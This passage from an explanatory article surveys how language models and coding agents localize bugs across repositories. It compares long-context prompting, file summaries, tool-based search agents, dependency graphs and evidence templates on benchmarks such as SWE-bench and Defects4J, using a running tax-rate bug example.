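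The questions give a more favourable picture, partly because they include the right answer among four options, which someone debugging code doesn't have. Maharaj and colleagues repeated some of them without the options and had another model judge the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 42.5% with 32,000 tokens of code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 76.6% to 44.7% with 512,000. Guessing alone would score 25% on the multiple-choice version, and a strict judge may reject some reasonable answers, so the gap overstates the difference in understanding. The gap was smaller in Java, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 69.3% with a million tokens.

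### Trouble within a single file

Length can be a problem well before a prompt contains a whole repository. In *RepoDebug*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) inserted 22 kinds of bugs into code from GitHub projects in eight programming languages. They call the test repository-level because some bugs affect other files, but they give the model only the buggy file, which averages about 2,000 tokens, and a list of possible bug types. The model gets no bug report or failing test. It must identify the bug type, give the line numbers and write a repair.

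Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, found at least one faulty line in 20.7% of files under 500 tokens and 13.5% of files between 500 and 1,000 tokens. In files with one bug, it found the right line for 11.2% of syntax errors, 11.7% of wrong references and 6.9% of logic errors. When a file had two to four bugs, it found at least one 24.8% of the time and all of them 0.1% of the time.

The oddest results are for syntax errors, which include mistakes that a compiler would usually catch at once. Claude named the right type for 54% of them. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, named the right type for 60% but the right line for only 6%. The models may have recognized many of the errors but miscounted the lines, as GPT-5-nano did in its patches. Liu and colleagues also found that models often reported errors that were not there. Their figures are useful for comparing kinds of bugs and lengths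 of code, but they probably understate how often a model could identify the faulty code by quoting it.

### Sending less than the full source

If extra code does harm, a shorter description of each file might work better than the source. *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization* (Caumartin, Chen and Costa, 2026) compared several descriptions on SWE-bench Verified. One was the file's path alone. Another was a "role-aware summary", a short text written by a language model that describes the file's main classes and functions and its job in the project. These summaries were about one twentieth the size of the source code.

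The models read prompts of at most 16,000 tokens, so the program split a large repository across many prompts and merged the answers. The table shows accuracy@5 for files, which is how often at least one correct file was among the first five.

| Model | Paths only | Summaries | Full source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 39.2% | 31.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 51.2% | 44.0% | 67.2% |
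| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 66.8% | 73.6% | 72.1% |

The largest model did slightly better with summaries than with the full source, at about a twentieth of the input. The two smaller models did worse with summaries than with paths alone. The largest model found a correct file for two thirds of the bugs from paths alone, which helps explain why the ranking by file name in Jiang and colleagues' compression step lost so little. It also means that a high score for files on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model traced the bug through the code.

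The largest model also found different bugs from summaries than from full source, and merging the two sets of results raised its accuracy@5 to 83.4%. Caumartin and colleagues then added summaries to the file search in Agentless and had the model rank the combined candidates, which raised accuracy@6 from 89.8% to 94.0%. Summaries suit ranking because a model can compare all the candidates at once. In most SWE-bench tasks, a 16,000-token prompt held the full source of only one to five of the 20 candidate files.

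A summary can help a model choose files but may leave out the fault. A good summary of the shop's loader would describe it as reading the settings and building a `Config` object. It probably wouldn't include the fact that the tax rate arrives as 20 instead of 0.20, because its writer would have no reason to think this important. The model still needs the source of both files to diagnose the bug. Summaries also cost money to write and need updating when the code changes.

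Compression can also help agents. *ContextSniper* (Luk, Najafi et al., 2026) gave an agent short extracts of code and program output, with the full text available on request. The agent used 51.5% fewer tokens, and the number of tasks it resolved differed by only one out of 50.

### Long prompts in 2026

The newest models in these long-code experiments date from 2025, and later models handle long text much better. GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of one million tokens for the model of the same name. Both windows are about half the size of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Jiang and colleagues expected compression to matter less as windows grew, but their average repository, at 1.4 million tokens after filtering, would not fit into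 either newer model's window.

Finding a passage in a long text is now close to solved. One OpenAI test hides eight similar items in a long text and asks for a particular one. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million.

Following a chain of links is harder. In the GraphWalks test, a model gets a long list of connections between points and must find, for example, which points can be reached from a given point in a certain number of steps. According to Agentpedia, a website that summarized Anthropic's own test results, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens of input and 79.4 with a million. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without some safety filters.

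GraphWalks is somewhat like tracing the shop's total from the invoice to the cart and on to the pricing module, except that it gives the model every connection, while a debugger has to work them out from the code. Neither test requires a model to notice that one file supplies a percentage and another uses it as a fraction. The two tests make it likely that repeating the 2025 experiments would produce better results, but they don't show how much better.

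Price is another obstacle. In 2025, DirectSolve cost $2.60 per bug on average, against $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. Caching, in which the provider stores a processed prompt for reuse, would have cut DirectSolve's cost to about $0.73 for later questions about the same code. But the saving depends on the code staying the same, and most repositories change constantly. A cache normally works only up to the first difference between two prompts, so an edit to a file near the start of the prompt can make most of the cache unusable.

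Long prompts now also carry a surcharge. In its *GPT-6 Astra* price list, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, charges $10 per million input tokens with a 272,000-token window and $20 with the full window. Filling the model's 922,000 tokens of input therefore costs about $18, excluding output, or a little under $2 if the whole prompt is already cached.

The companies present these models mainly as agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that finds root causes its predecessors missed in very large repositories, testing its work as it goes and coordinating other agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement introduces a new way for Codex, the company's coding agent, to save and retrieve information when a long session fills its context window. An agent can fill even a million-token window while debugging.

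## Searching the repository with tools

An agent can find a bug without reading most of the repository, so the code doesn't all have to fit in the context window. But a search that goes wrong early may never reach the bug.

### The search loop

Most search agents run some version of this loop:

```text
context = bug report + list of files + descriptions of the tools
repeat until the turn limit:
    the model reads the context and revises its hypothesis
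    the model writes a tool call or a final answer
    if it wrote an answer: stop
    the harness runs the tool call
    context = context + tool call + result
ask the model for its best answer from the context so far
```

An agent given the report about the online shop's 2100.00 invoice and a list of the shop's files could find the fault in four tool calls.

| Tool call | Result | Revised hypothesis |
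|---|---|---|
| Open `invoice/render.py` | `total_line` prints the result of `cart_total` | The number was wrong before it reached the invoice |
| Search for `def cart_total` | `cart/checkout.py` adds up the prices and passes the sum to `add_tax` | Either the sum or the tax is wrong |
| Search for `def add_tax` | `pricing/totals.py` multiplies by `1 + config.tax_rate` | 2100 is 21 times 100, so the rate was 20 |
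| Search for `tax_rate` | `config/loader.py` copies the rate from the settings file, where it is 20 | The loader supplies a percentage, but the pricing module expects a fraction |

The agent then stops and names line 3 of `config/loader.py`. Its first three tool calls follow the program's function calls from the invoice to the pricing module, where those calls end. The pricing module doesn't call the loader or need to import it, because the program builds the configuration at startup and passes it along. Only the shared name `tax_rate` connects the two files. In a larger codebase, the last search would also list every other module that uses the rate, which would help the agent decide whether to repair the loader or the pricing module.

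### SHERLOC

SHERLOC, the harness that Tamoyan and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps close to this loop. It removes documentation, build output and similar folders from the list of files, then gives the model four tools:

- View File shows a file or a range of its lines, and suggests a correction if the model gets the path slightly wrong.
- Codebase Search finds an exact piece of text anywhere in the repository, ignoring capitals, and shows the lines around it.
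- Repository Tree shows the list of files again, with the length of each.
- Connected Tree shows which files a given file imports and which files import it.

The model can't write its own shell commands or run the program. This prevents it from wasting turns on faulty commands and lets SHERLOC work with reasoning models that weren't trained to use tools.

The harness can recover from several problems during a search. If the conversation gets too long, it drops older results but keeps the bug report and the latest turns. It sends a warning when the model repeats the same call, and it runs a badly formatted call if the meaning is clear. When a response runs too long, it prompts the model for a shorter one. Near the 20-turn limit, it prompts the model to stop searching and answer from the evidence it has.

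The answer includes a five-part "finding" for each location: why the location matters, the root cause, a suggested repair, other code the repair could affect, and tests to add or change. One bug in Requests, a Python library for web requests, turned the method name `GET` into the text `b'GET'` when a program supplied it as bytes. SHERLOC found the conversion in `sessions.py`, identified the cause (Python 3 produces a debugging description of the bytes there), and suggested decoding them instead.

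With Qwen3-235B, an open-weight reasoning model, SHERLOC achieved 84.33% accuracy@1 for files on SWE-bench Lite and 81.27% recall@1 on SWE-bench Verified, taking about five turns per bug. The best earlier results in the comparison were 83.21% on Lite and 68.03% on Verified. About half of SHERLOC's lead on Verified came from using a larger model, since the earlier system used a model with 32 billion parameters and SHERLOC scored 75.07% with one of similar size. On Lite, Al Mamun and Uddin report a higher score of 86.7% for BLAgent with a commercial model.

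Finding the right lines is much harder. On Verified, SHERLOC's line ranges fully covered only 41.28% of the blocks that developers had changed.

Tamoyan and colleagues also removed one component at a time and reran SHERLOC on 100 bugs from SWE-Gym, a separate collection of Python tasks. They measured F1, which combines the share of named files that are correct with the share of correct files named. Removing View File lowered F1 by 7.0 points, and removing the final instruction to answer lowered it by 5.0. Removing Connected Tree lowered the share of named files that were correct by 5.6 points, while removing Repository Tree lowered it by only 0.7, probably because the model already has the list of files in its prompt. With 100 bugs, differences of a few points could be due to chance. But the tools clearly help as a group, since the same model's recall@1 on Verified fell from 81.27% to 68.28%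 without any of them.

### What the token counts include

A search can use many more tokens than its conversation contains, because the harness normally resends the whole conversation at every turn. If a conversation grows by 3,000 tokens a turn, it contains 30,000 tokens after ten turns, but the model has processed 3,000 + 6,000 + … + 30,000 = 165,000. Caching makes the repeated tokens cheaper but doesn't reduce their number.

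SHERLOC's reported average of 28,600 tokens per bug appears to count each part of the conversation once. About two thirds of those tokens are the model's own reasoning. The average rose from 21,300 tokens for the easiest bugs to 35,100 for the hardest, although the number of turns rose only from 4.2 to 5.2.

Tamoyan and colleagues included repeated text when they counted tokens for agents that repair bugs, but not when they counted SHERLOC's. Across ten combinations of model and harness, the repair agents processed between 102,000 and 1.6 million tokens per bug before their first edit. If SHERLOC's conversations grew evenly, counting its tokens the same way would give roughly 80,000 instead of 28,600. The lower count makes one of the paper's headline results look too good. Repair agents that received SHERLOC's findings reportedly used 36.7% fewer tokens before their first edit, but that figure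 adds only 28,600 tokens for SHERLOC's own search.

The finding that repair agents spend 48% of their turns locating the fault counts everything an agent does before its first edit, which can include checking the installation and reading tests. The share spent purely on finding the bug is therefore probably lower.

### Fixed pipelines

Agentless follows a fixed order of steps, so the model doesn't decide what to do next. *RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A model picks suspicious files from their names and folders, and a separate search adds files whose code resembles the bug report. The model then chooses functions and classes from the top three files, and finally lines. This takes few calls and has a predictable cost, but a file left off the early list can't be added later.

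RGFL adds more reasoning to this pipeline. The model reads one candidate file at a time and explains what the code does and how it might relate to the bug. It then uses these explanations to rank the files, and the system repeats the process for functions and classes.

In one bug from the astronomy library Astropy, tables exported to HTML ignored the user's chosen number formats. Agentless selected two pieces of code that set up and process HTML tables. RGFL selected the `write` function, after explaining that it bypassed the usual formatting step. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in both systems, RGFL raised the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs with a correct file ranked first from 71.4% to 85%. The share with exactly the right functions and classes selected rose from 36% to 69%. The maximum possible was 80%, because the top three files included all the necessary ones for only 80% of the bugs.

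The extra reasoning made the pipeline 3.7 times as expensive, at about $4.40 per bug. Reading each file in isolation could also miss a fault like the shop's, because the loader looks correct on its own.

### Dependency graphs

LocAgent maps the repository before it searches. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this map as a graph of folders, files, classes and functions, with links that record which of these contain, import, call or inherit from others. The agent can search for a name, follow links over several steps or fetch the source code of anything it finds.

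With the graph, the agent doesn't have to reconstruct these relationships through text searches. A single request can return every function that calls `add_tax`, without the comments that mention the name. But the agent can follow only the links that the graph contains. In the shop, calls lead from the invoice to the cart and then to the pricing module, but no call or import leads from there to the loader, so the agent would have to go back to searching for a name.

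### Planning the search in advance

Warrier and colleagues tested whether a model needs to see each result before choosing what to read next. Their system CuraLoc, published in October 2026, makes three decisions with its main model:

1. The model chooses up to 15 files from the bug report and an outline of the repository. It considers which files define the behaviour, which run during the failure and which should contain the correction.
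2. It reads short descriptions of the functions and classes in these files, typically more than 300 of them, and chooses about seven as starting points. For each one, it also decides whether to fetch the code that calls it, the code it calls, other methods in the same class, or related versions in parent and child classes.
3. An ordinary program fetches the requested code, and the model ranks the places to edit.

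The table compares CuraLoc with three other systems on 454 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. RepoSearcher is an agent that alternates between reasoning and retrieving code. The accuracy figures use the strict Func@1 measure, on which a perfect system would score 73.8%. The token counts include all input and output during the search, so they can't be compared with SHERLOC's 28,600.

| System | Located, GPT-5.2 | Tokens per bug | Located, GPT-6 Astra | Tokens per bug |
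|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuraLoc | 59.3% | 125,700 | 67.0% | 138,900 |
| RepoSearcher | 56.2% | 72,100 | 66.7% | 105,000 |
| LocAgent | 53.8% | 1,292,700 | 63.2% | 95,300 |
| Agentless | 39.6% | – | 59.7% | 28,200 |

With GPT-5.2, CuraLoc was more accurate than LocAgent and used about a tenth of the tokens. With GPT-6 Astra, LocAgent's token use fell by 93%, and CuraLoc used the most tokens of the four methods. LocAgent's totals cover two complete searches per bug, while CuraLoc's include the tens of thousands of tokens a smaller model used to write the descriptions. A team could reuse those descriptions for later bugs in the same code, but the experiment did not allow this.

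The systems also differed less in accuracy with the stronger model. CuraLoc's lead over Agentless shrank from 19.7 points to 7.3, and its lead over RepoSearcher fell to one bug. This suggests that search design matters less as models improve, although each system had only one run with GPT-6 Astra.

A model that plans ahead can't change its plan after reading the code. In the GPT-5.2 runs, 93.9% of CuraLoc's misses involved a function or class that it had never selected for reading. A miss here means that its first ten answers did not include every correct location. In the shop example, an agent learns that the rate was 20 only when it reads `add_tax`. CuraLoc would have to choose the loader before that, from a description such as "builds a configuration from the settings". None of its four ways of fetching related code leads from the pricing module to the loader.

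### Memory from past commits

Programmers who know a project well often remember where similar bugs turned up before. Wang and colleagues gave LocAgent a similar memory, built from the 7,000 commits before each bug report. The agent could search the commit messages, open old patches, and read summaries of the 200 most frequently edited files. To keep answers from leaking into the memory, the researchers removed issues whose text overlapped with the test report, along with their commits. In the shop example, an agent that found an old commit titled "convert discount from percent to fraction" could go straight to the loader.

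With GPT-4o, the memory increased how often the first five files included every correct one, from 71.6% to 76.5% of bugs in SWE-bench Verified. On 130 bugs from SWE-bench-Live, a newer benchmark, the rate rose from 63.1% to 66.2%, a difference of only four bugs.

The benefit depended on the project's history. For the documentation tool Sphinx, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 59.1%. For projects with fewer than 10,000 commits, it fell from 67.4% to 54.3%, probably because the agent spent its time on irrelevant old changes. Each file summary cost $0.23, or about $46 per project, and searches became more expensive on average. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one might ignore useless memories more easily or need the useful ones less.

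### How much irrelevant code agents read

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) compares the code that agents retrieve with the code they need. Experienced developers started from the correct patches for 1,136 tasks in eight programming languages and marked the code that someone would need to read to write each patch. The table shows results for five agents, all using GPT-5, on 500 of these tasks.

| Agent | Needed lines that it retrieved | Retrieved lines that were needed | Resolve rate |
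|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

Between 68% and 81% of the retrieved lines were outside the marked code. Some of this reading was probably useful. An agent that opens the shop's cart module and rules it out has narrowed its search, even if the repair doesn't depend on that file.

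mini-SWE-agent has only basic shell commands, yet it found more of the needed lines than any of the more elaborate agents. *CONTEXTBENCH* therefore suggests that their designers may have over-engineered them. The resolve rates give this less support. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, retrieved the largest share of irrelevant lines but resolved 20 more tasks than mini-SWE-agent.

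Models also differ in how much code they read at a time. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 retrieved code about six times per task, with 119 lines each time. Devstral 2 retrieved code 22 times, with 12 lines each time, and cost twice as much ($0.91 compared with $0.45). Reading in small pieces can cost more when every piece requires another call to the model.

### Where the search breaks

A keyword search can fail because users and programmers use different words. A customer might report that "VAT is wrong", but a text search for "VAT" finds nothing if the shop's code calls it `tax_rate`. Al Mamun and Uddin address this in BLAgent by having a model rewrite each report as two queries. One lists likely functions and modules, and the other describes the actual and expected behaviour. BLAgent then searches for code similar in meaning to these queries and has a model inspect only the files it finds. Its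 model fees were about one eighteenth of LocAgent's when both used the same model.

Searching by meaning has its own problem, because code often contains similar names for different things. When Wang and colleagues compared search methods for their repository memory on Django bugs, matching exact words gave 79.7% accuracy and matching by meaning gave 73.6%. They suspect that matching by meaning treats names such as `MigrationWriter` and `OperationWriter` as similar, although the two classes do different jobs.

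Text search also misses links that a program creates only when it runs. Suppose the shop's loader contained `Config(**settings)`, which passes every entry in the settings under its own name. The loader would still supply the rate of 20, but the text `tax_rate` would no longer appear in it, so the agent's fourth search would find only the pricing module and perhaps the settings file. Dependency graphs can miss links too. If several files define a function with the same name and CuraLoc can't determine which one a call would use, it leaves that call out of its graph.

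Code graphs can miss more links when a project uses several languages. *Multi-CoLoR* (Vats, De and colleagues, 2026) extends LocAgent to an AMD codebase that combines C++ with QML, a language for user interfaces. Its graph covers both languages, but its import and inheritance links stay within one language, so an agent may have no direct link from a button in QML to the C++ code behind it. Bug reports may not point to the code either. One sample report describes a "Submit" button whose label sits slightly too low in dark mode, without mentioning any code. The system therefore looks up similar past issues first and uses the locations of their fixes to narrow the search. On 140 issues, this combination had the highest accuracy@5 of the methods tested and needed fewer tool calls.

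Tools designed for Python can also do badly on other languages. Sepidband and colleagues found that OrcaLoca, another search agent, identified exactly the right functions and classes for 45% of the Python bugs in SWE-bench Verified but only 9% of a set of Java bugs.

Some agents stop too early. In one bug, Django generated database-update files that lacked a necessary import. LocAgent found some of the code involved but stopped before it reached the file that writes the imports. In SHERLOC, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used no tools on 10% of the bugs, despite instructions to start with a tool call. Its recall@1 was 69.3% on those bugs and 73.6% on the rest.

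When a model searches properly, it fails more often by choosing the wrong code than by stopping early. Tamoyan and colleagues examined 55 bugs for which SHERLOC, using Qwen3-235B, made the wrong first choice. They attributed only one to too little searching. In 22 cases, the model had reached the right area, and often opened the right file, before choosing another. In 15 more, it chose the wrong file in the correct folder. Warrier and colleagues found the same weakness in LocAgent with GPT-5.2. In 182 of its 284 failures, its tools had already returned the complete code of every function and class that needed editing.

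## What step-by-step reasoning adds

A model that has already opened the faulty file can still blame a different one, and more searching won't correct that. The model has to work out what the code does with particular values and compare the result with the expected one.

### Tracing a value back to its source

Reasoning about a failure that crosses modules usually involves four activities: stating what should have happened, following a value through the calls, checking each assumption against the code, and ruling out other causes. For the shop's invoice, a model might write:

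```text
Premise   Goods for 100 should come to 120.00, but the invoice shows 2100.00.
Trace     total_line prints the result of cart_total, which returns add_tax(net, config).
Check     add_tax returns net * (1 + config.tax_rate), and load_config sets the rate to 20.
Rival     The prices might add up to 2100. But then the total would be 2100 * 21 = 44,100.
Result    net was 100 and the rate was 20, but add_tax needs 0.20.
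```

The step that tests a rival cause rules out both 21 copies of the item and a stray delivery charge of 2000, which a chat assistant with only `total_line` could not do.

The check matters just as much. Suppose the model never opens `add_tax` and assumes from the name that it adds 20%. Working backwards from 2100, it would calculate that the prices came to 1750 and start looking for a fault in the cart. Its arithmetic would be correct, but its later conclusions would be wrong because they relied on that assumption.

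*CMind* (Su and McMillan, 2026) builds this kind of tracing into an agent that looks for memory bugs in C programs. Su and McMillan modelled the agent on how they had seen programmers work. The agent picks up to three starting points from the bug report and selects a chain of function calls. It then reasons forward from the start of the chain or backward from the failure.

One of their bugs crashed OBS, a program for recording video, when a helper function tried to use a module that did not exist. The agent traced the missing module back two calls, to a toolbar that had requested a Windows audio module, which is never available on Linux. It also found that three similar toolbars check whether their module exists before using it. That comparison is a good reason to blame the toolbar instead of the helper function where the crash occurred.

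The agent correctly diagnosed 15 of 20 bugs with OpenAI's o4-mini and 16 with GPT-5 mini. Most of the bug reports included a stack trace or clear steps leading to the bug. When a report gave no clue about where the failure appeared, the agent's reasoning tended to go wrong.

### How errors compound

Each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. In a hypothetical diagnosis with five independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would get all five right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

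Now suppose the model notices half of its wrong steps and redoes them as often as necessary, with the same 90% chance of being right each time. Out of 100 attempts at a step, 90 are right, five are wrong and stay in the chain, and five are wrong and get redone. Of the 95 attempts that stand, 90 are right, or 94.7%. The chance of getting all five steps right is then 76%.

| Steps in the chain | No checking | Half of the wrong steps caught |
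|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 76% |
| 10 | 35% | 58% |
| 20 | 12% | 34% |

In real debugging, the steps aren't independent, because one mistaken belief about `add_tax` would spoil several later steps. Some mistakes do no harm, and reading a later file may expose an earlier error. A check can also wrongly reject a correct step. But checking tends to help more as the chain gets longer, and finding faults several modules away takes long chains.

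### A template that asks for evidence

Ugare and Chandra tried to reduce the number of unchecked steps by giving the model a form to fill in, which they call a certificate. For fault localization, it has four parts. The model states premises about what the failing test does and expects. It lists each important function on the path from the test, with its file, line and behaviour. It then makes claims about where the code departs from a premise, and finally ranks its predictions, citing a claim for each. Filled in for the shop, the form might include these lines:

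```text
PREMISE T1    The test fills a cart with goods for 100 and expects 120.00.
METHOD        add_tax, pricing/totals.py line 3: returns net * (1 + config.tax_rate)
METHOD        load_config, config/loader.py line 3: passes on 20 from the settings file
CLAIM D1      config/loader.py line 3 supplies 20, which makes the total 2100.00
              and contradicts T1.
PREDICTION 1  config/loader.py line 3, supported by D1
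```

Before it opens a file during the search, the agent also has to write down what it expects to find. After reading the file, it records whether the code confirmed, refuted or refined that hypothesis.

The form uses ordinary language, so no program can verify it. In Ugare and Chandra's own error analysis, some agents assumed what a function did despite the instruction to trace it. Their claim that the agent can't skip cases or make unsupported claims is therefore too strong.

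The paper's main example compares two Django patches that are both meant to print the last two digits of a year before 1000, such as 476. The first passes the year to a function called `format`, asks for four digits and keeps the last two. The second divides the year by 100 and prints the remainder as two digits.

Python has a built-in `format` function that would turn 476 into "0476", so both patches appear to produce "76". Reasoning freely, the model concluded that the patches were equivalent. With the template, it had to look up the definition of each function and found that this Django file defines its own `format` at line 340. That function expects a date, so the first patch crashes when it passes a number. When reasoning freely, the model had made the same mistake as someone who assumes from its name that `add_tax` adds 20%.

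Ugare and Chandra tested the template on 200 patches written by an agent, half of them correct. The model had to decide, without running any tests, whether each patch would get the same test results as the developers' patch.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call with the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call with the patches and the full files they change | 82.0% | 87.5% |
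| Agent, free reasoning | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent, template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Access to the repository alone did little to improve accuracy. Opus 4.5 was about as accurate with a single call as it was when run as an agent, and the agent became more accurate only when it also had the template. The template also roughly doubled the number of steps the agents took, from 20 to 38 for Opus, so some of the gain came from reading more code. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of better reasoning about the same code.

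On 170 harder pairs of patches, the template raised Opus's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took 2.8 times as many steps. In about half of the remaining errors, the model declared two patches equivalent when only one passed the tests. It had usually missed a path through the code or one of the checks in a test. When the source code of an outside library was unavailable, the model sometimes guessed a function's behavior from its name.

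### The template on Defects4J

Finding a bug is harder than comparing two patches, because the model has to choose where to look. Ugare and Chandra tested bug finding on two samples of Java bugs from Defects4J. The smaller sample contained only bugs whose relevant files fitted into one prompt, which let the researchers compare a single call with an agent. The table shows how often the model's first guess, or its first five guesses, covered every hunk the developers changed, and how often those guesses covered at least one.

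| Model and method | Bugs | Every hunk, first guess | Every hunk, first five | Any hunk, first guess | Any hunk, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, single-shot, free | 36 | 36.1% | 55.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| Opus 4.5, single-shot, template | 36 | 41.7% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 77.8% |
| Opus 4.5, agent, free | 43 | 46.5% | 60.5% | 65.1% | 81.4% |
| Opus 4.5, agent, template | 43 | 53.5% | 72.1% | 72.1% | 88.4% |
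| Opus 4.5, agent, free | 90 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 65.6% |
| Opus 4.5, agent, template | 90 | 34.4% | 47.8% | 58.9% | 68.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5, agent, free | 90 | 20.0% | 31.1% | 35.6% | 51.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5, agent, template | 90 | 16.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Ugare and Chandra report 43 usable bugs in the smaller sample, but the single-shot percentages fit only a total of 36. For example, 36.1% is 13 out of 36, but no whole number out of 43 gives that percentage. The single-shot and agent results therefore don't cover the same set of bugs, and Ugare and Chandra don't explain what happened to the other seven.

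If the 36 bugs are among the 43, the agent keeps its lead in finding at least one hunk. It did so for 35 of the 43 bugs, while the single-shot model's free reasoning would have reached 32 even if it had found all seven missing bugs. Under the stricter rule, finding all seven would have put the single-shot model ahead, 27 to 26, so the agent's advantage there could be due to the different sets of bugs.

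The effect of the template is easier to judge, because each pair of rows uses the same access and apparently the same bugs. With the template, Opus's five guesses covered every hunk for three more bugs out of 36 in the single-shot runs, five more out of 43 in the agent runs, and four more out of 90 in the larger sample. All three differences favor the template, but they are small enough that repeated runs might change them.

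Sonnet 4.5 got no benefit on the larger sample, where its first guess hit a correct hunk for 27 bugs with the template and 32 without it. Only Opus improved consistently at fault localization, though Ugare and Chandra describe the template's improvement as consistent. Sonnet also gained almost nothing on 15 questions about how code works (84.2% to 84.8%), while Opus rose from 78.3% to 87.0%. But the template helped both models compare patches, so Sonnet being a weaker model doesn't fully explain these results.

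A bug in Mockito, a Java testing library, shows how the template can help. Mockito keeps a table that describes types, and one function replaced a safe entry in that table with an entry that pointed to itself. Another function later kept following that entry until the program ran out of memory for function calls. Reasoning without the template, Opus correctly described the endless loop but named the looping function as the cause. With the template, it traced how the entry got into the table and compared a type that refers to itself with one that doesn't. It then ranked first the function that had overwritten the entry, which is where the developers made their fix, and ranked the looping function second, as another place where a fix might work.

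The template can also make a wrong answer look better supported. One of the 15 questions asked whether a Python program needed a check for an empty folder name. The model traced five functions, found a real case in which the name could be empty, and answered that the check was necessary. It had missed that later code already handled this case.

Ugare and Chandra sorted the remaining Defects4J failures into four types:

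- The fault was in a class that the test did not call directly, like the configuration class in Commons CSV.
- The repair covered several files, and the model did not find them all.
- The bug required specialist knowledge, such as how to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix accurately.
- The developers had changed more than five separate regions, which five guesses could not cover. This applied to five of the 90 bugs and is a limit of the scoring, not of the model's reasoning.

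The model may have found some of the bugs from memory. For one bug in the Closure compiler, the agent named the right location after seeing only the test, before opening any source file. Defects4J has been public for years, so the model could have seen the repair in training. Memorization raises the scores with and without the template, but it may also shrink the template's measured benefit, since a model that remembers the answer doesn't need to trace the code.

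### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Tamoyan and colleagues ran two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in their search harness, SHERLOC. One was a reasoning model and the other was an "instruct" model, which answers without a long chain of thought. On SWE-bench Verified, the reasoning version had a file-level recall@1 of 74.0%, compared with 10.2% for the instruct version. The gap was similar on SWE-bench Lite (76.7% and 11.7%).

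Most of that gap came from the 87% of runs in which the instruct version gave no valid output. If those runs scored zero, its recall in the other 13% was about 78% on Verified, slightly above the reasoning version's average. The bugs in the runs it finished may have been easier, so this doesn't mean the two versions are equally good at diagnosis. But the experiment mainly measured whether a small model could follow SHERLOC's procedure of calling tools over several turns and then answering in the right format, and reasoning helped a great deal with that.

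Two larger models gave the opposite result. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, had a recall@1 of 79.53% on Verified, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had 73.63%. R1 took 3.2 turns per bug, compared with 4.7 for V3. R1 used no tools on some bugs, but these don't account for the gap, since its recall on the rest was still well below V3's average. Tamoyan and colleagues suspect that R1 followed the instructions less closely because its prompt format does not separate them from the rest of the text.

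R1 named exactly the right set of files more often than V3 did, for 65.2% of the bugs against 60.2%. V3's line ranges covered more of the developers' changes (54.4% against 37.7%), but they were also much wider. An ordinary model like V3 can also write some reasoning in its replies, and a loop with tools gives it several chances to do so. The comparison is therefore between a model trained for long reasoning and one that probably reasons more briefly and looks at more code.

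Some models let the user switch reasoning on and off, which gives a fairer test because everything else stays the same. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B both ways on 328 real bugs in Python projects, taken from the BugsInPy collection. The prompt normally contained the faulty function and, where available, the failing test, so most of the localization was already done. The model had no tools and one attempt at a repair. Over five runs, it fixed an average of 3.5% of the bugs (about 11) with reasoning off and 7.9% (about 26) with it on. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five runs.

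Reasoning therefore more than doubled the success rate but left more than nine out of ten bugs unfixed. Huang and colleagues did not measure how many failures came from the diagnosis and how many from writing or applying the patch. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning also helped a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with the related task of repairing tests that no longer matched the program. The model did better with reasoning on at all four amounts of context tested.

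### Asking for reasoning, and getting more of it

Before reasoning models, people got a similar effect by telling an ordinary model to work step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Xiao and colleagues tested it in 2025 on the same Java bugs they had used for plain prompts. The table gives the chance that at least one of ten answers names exactly the right set of lines. The Defects4J prompts include the bug report.

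| Model | Small programs, plain | Small programs, step by step | Defects4J, plain | Defects4J, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.4% | 35.3% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.2% | 47.4% | 15.0% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.7% | 67.3% | 23.9% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7% | 49.9% | 11.6% | 19.1% |

On the small programs, the instruction made every model worse. On Defects4J, it helped DeepSeek-V3 a lot and Qwen slightly, while Gemini got worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before answering without being told to, so the instruction may have added little for it, though that wouldn't explain a drop of five points. GPT-4.1 mini's sharp drop on the small programs may be partly a formatting problem. The researchers discarded answers they couldn't match to lines in the file, and a long explanation leaves more room for formatting mistakes.

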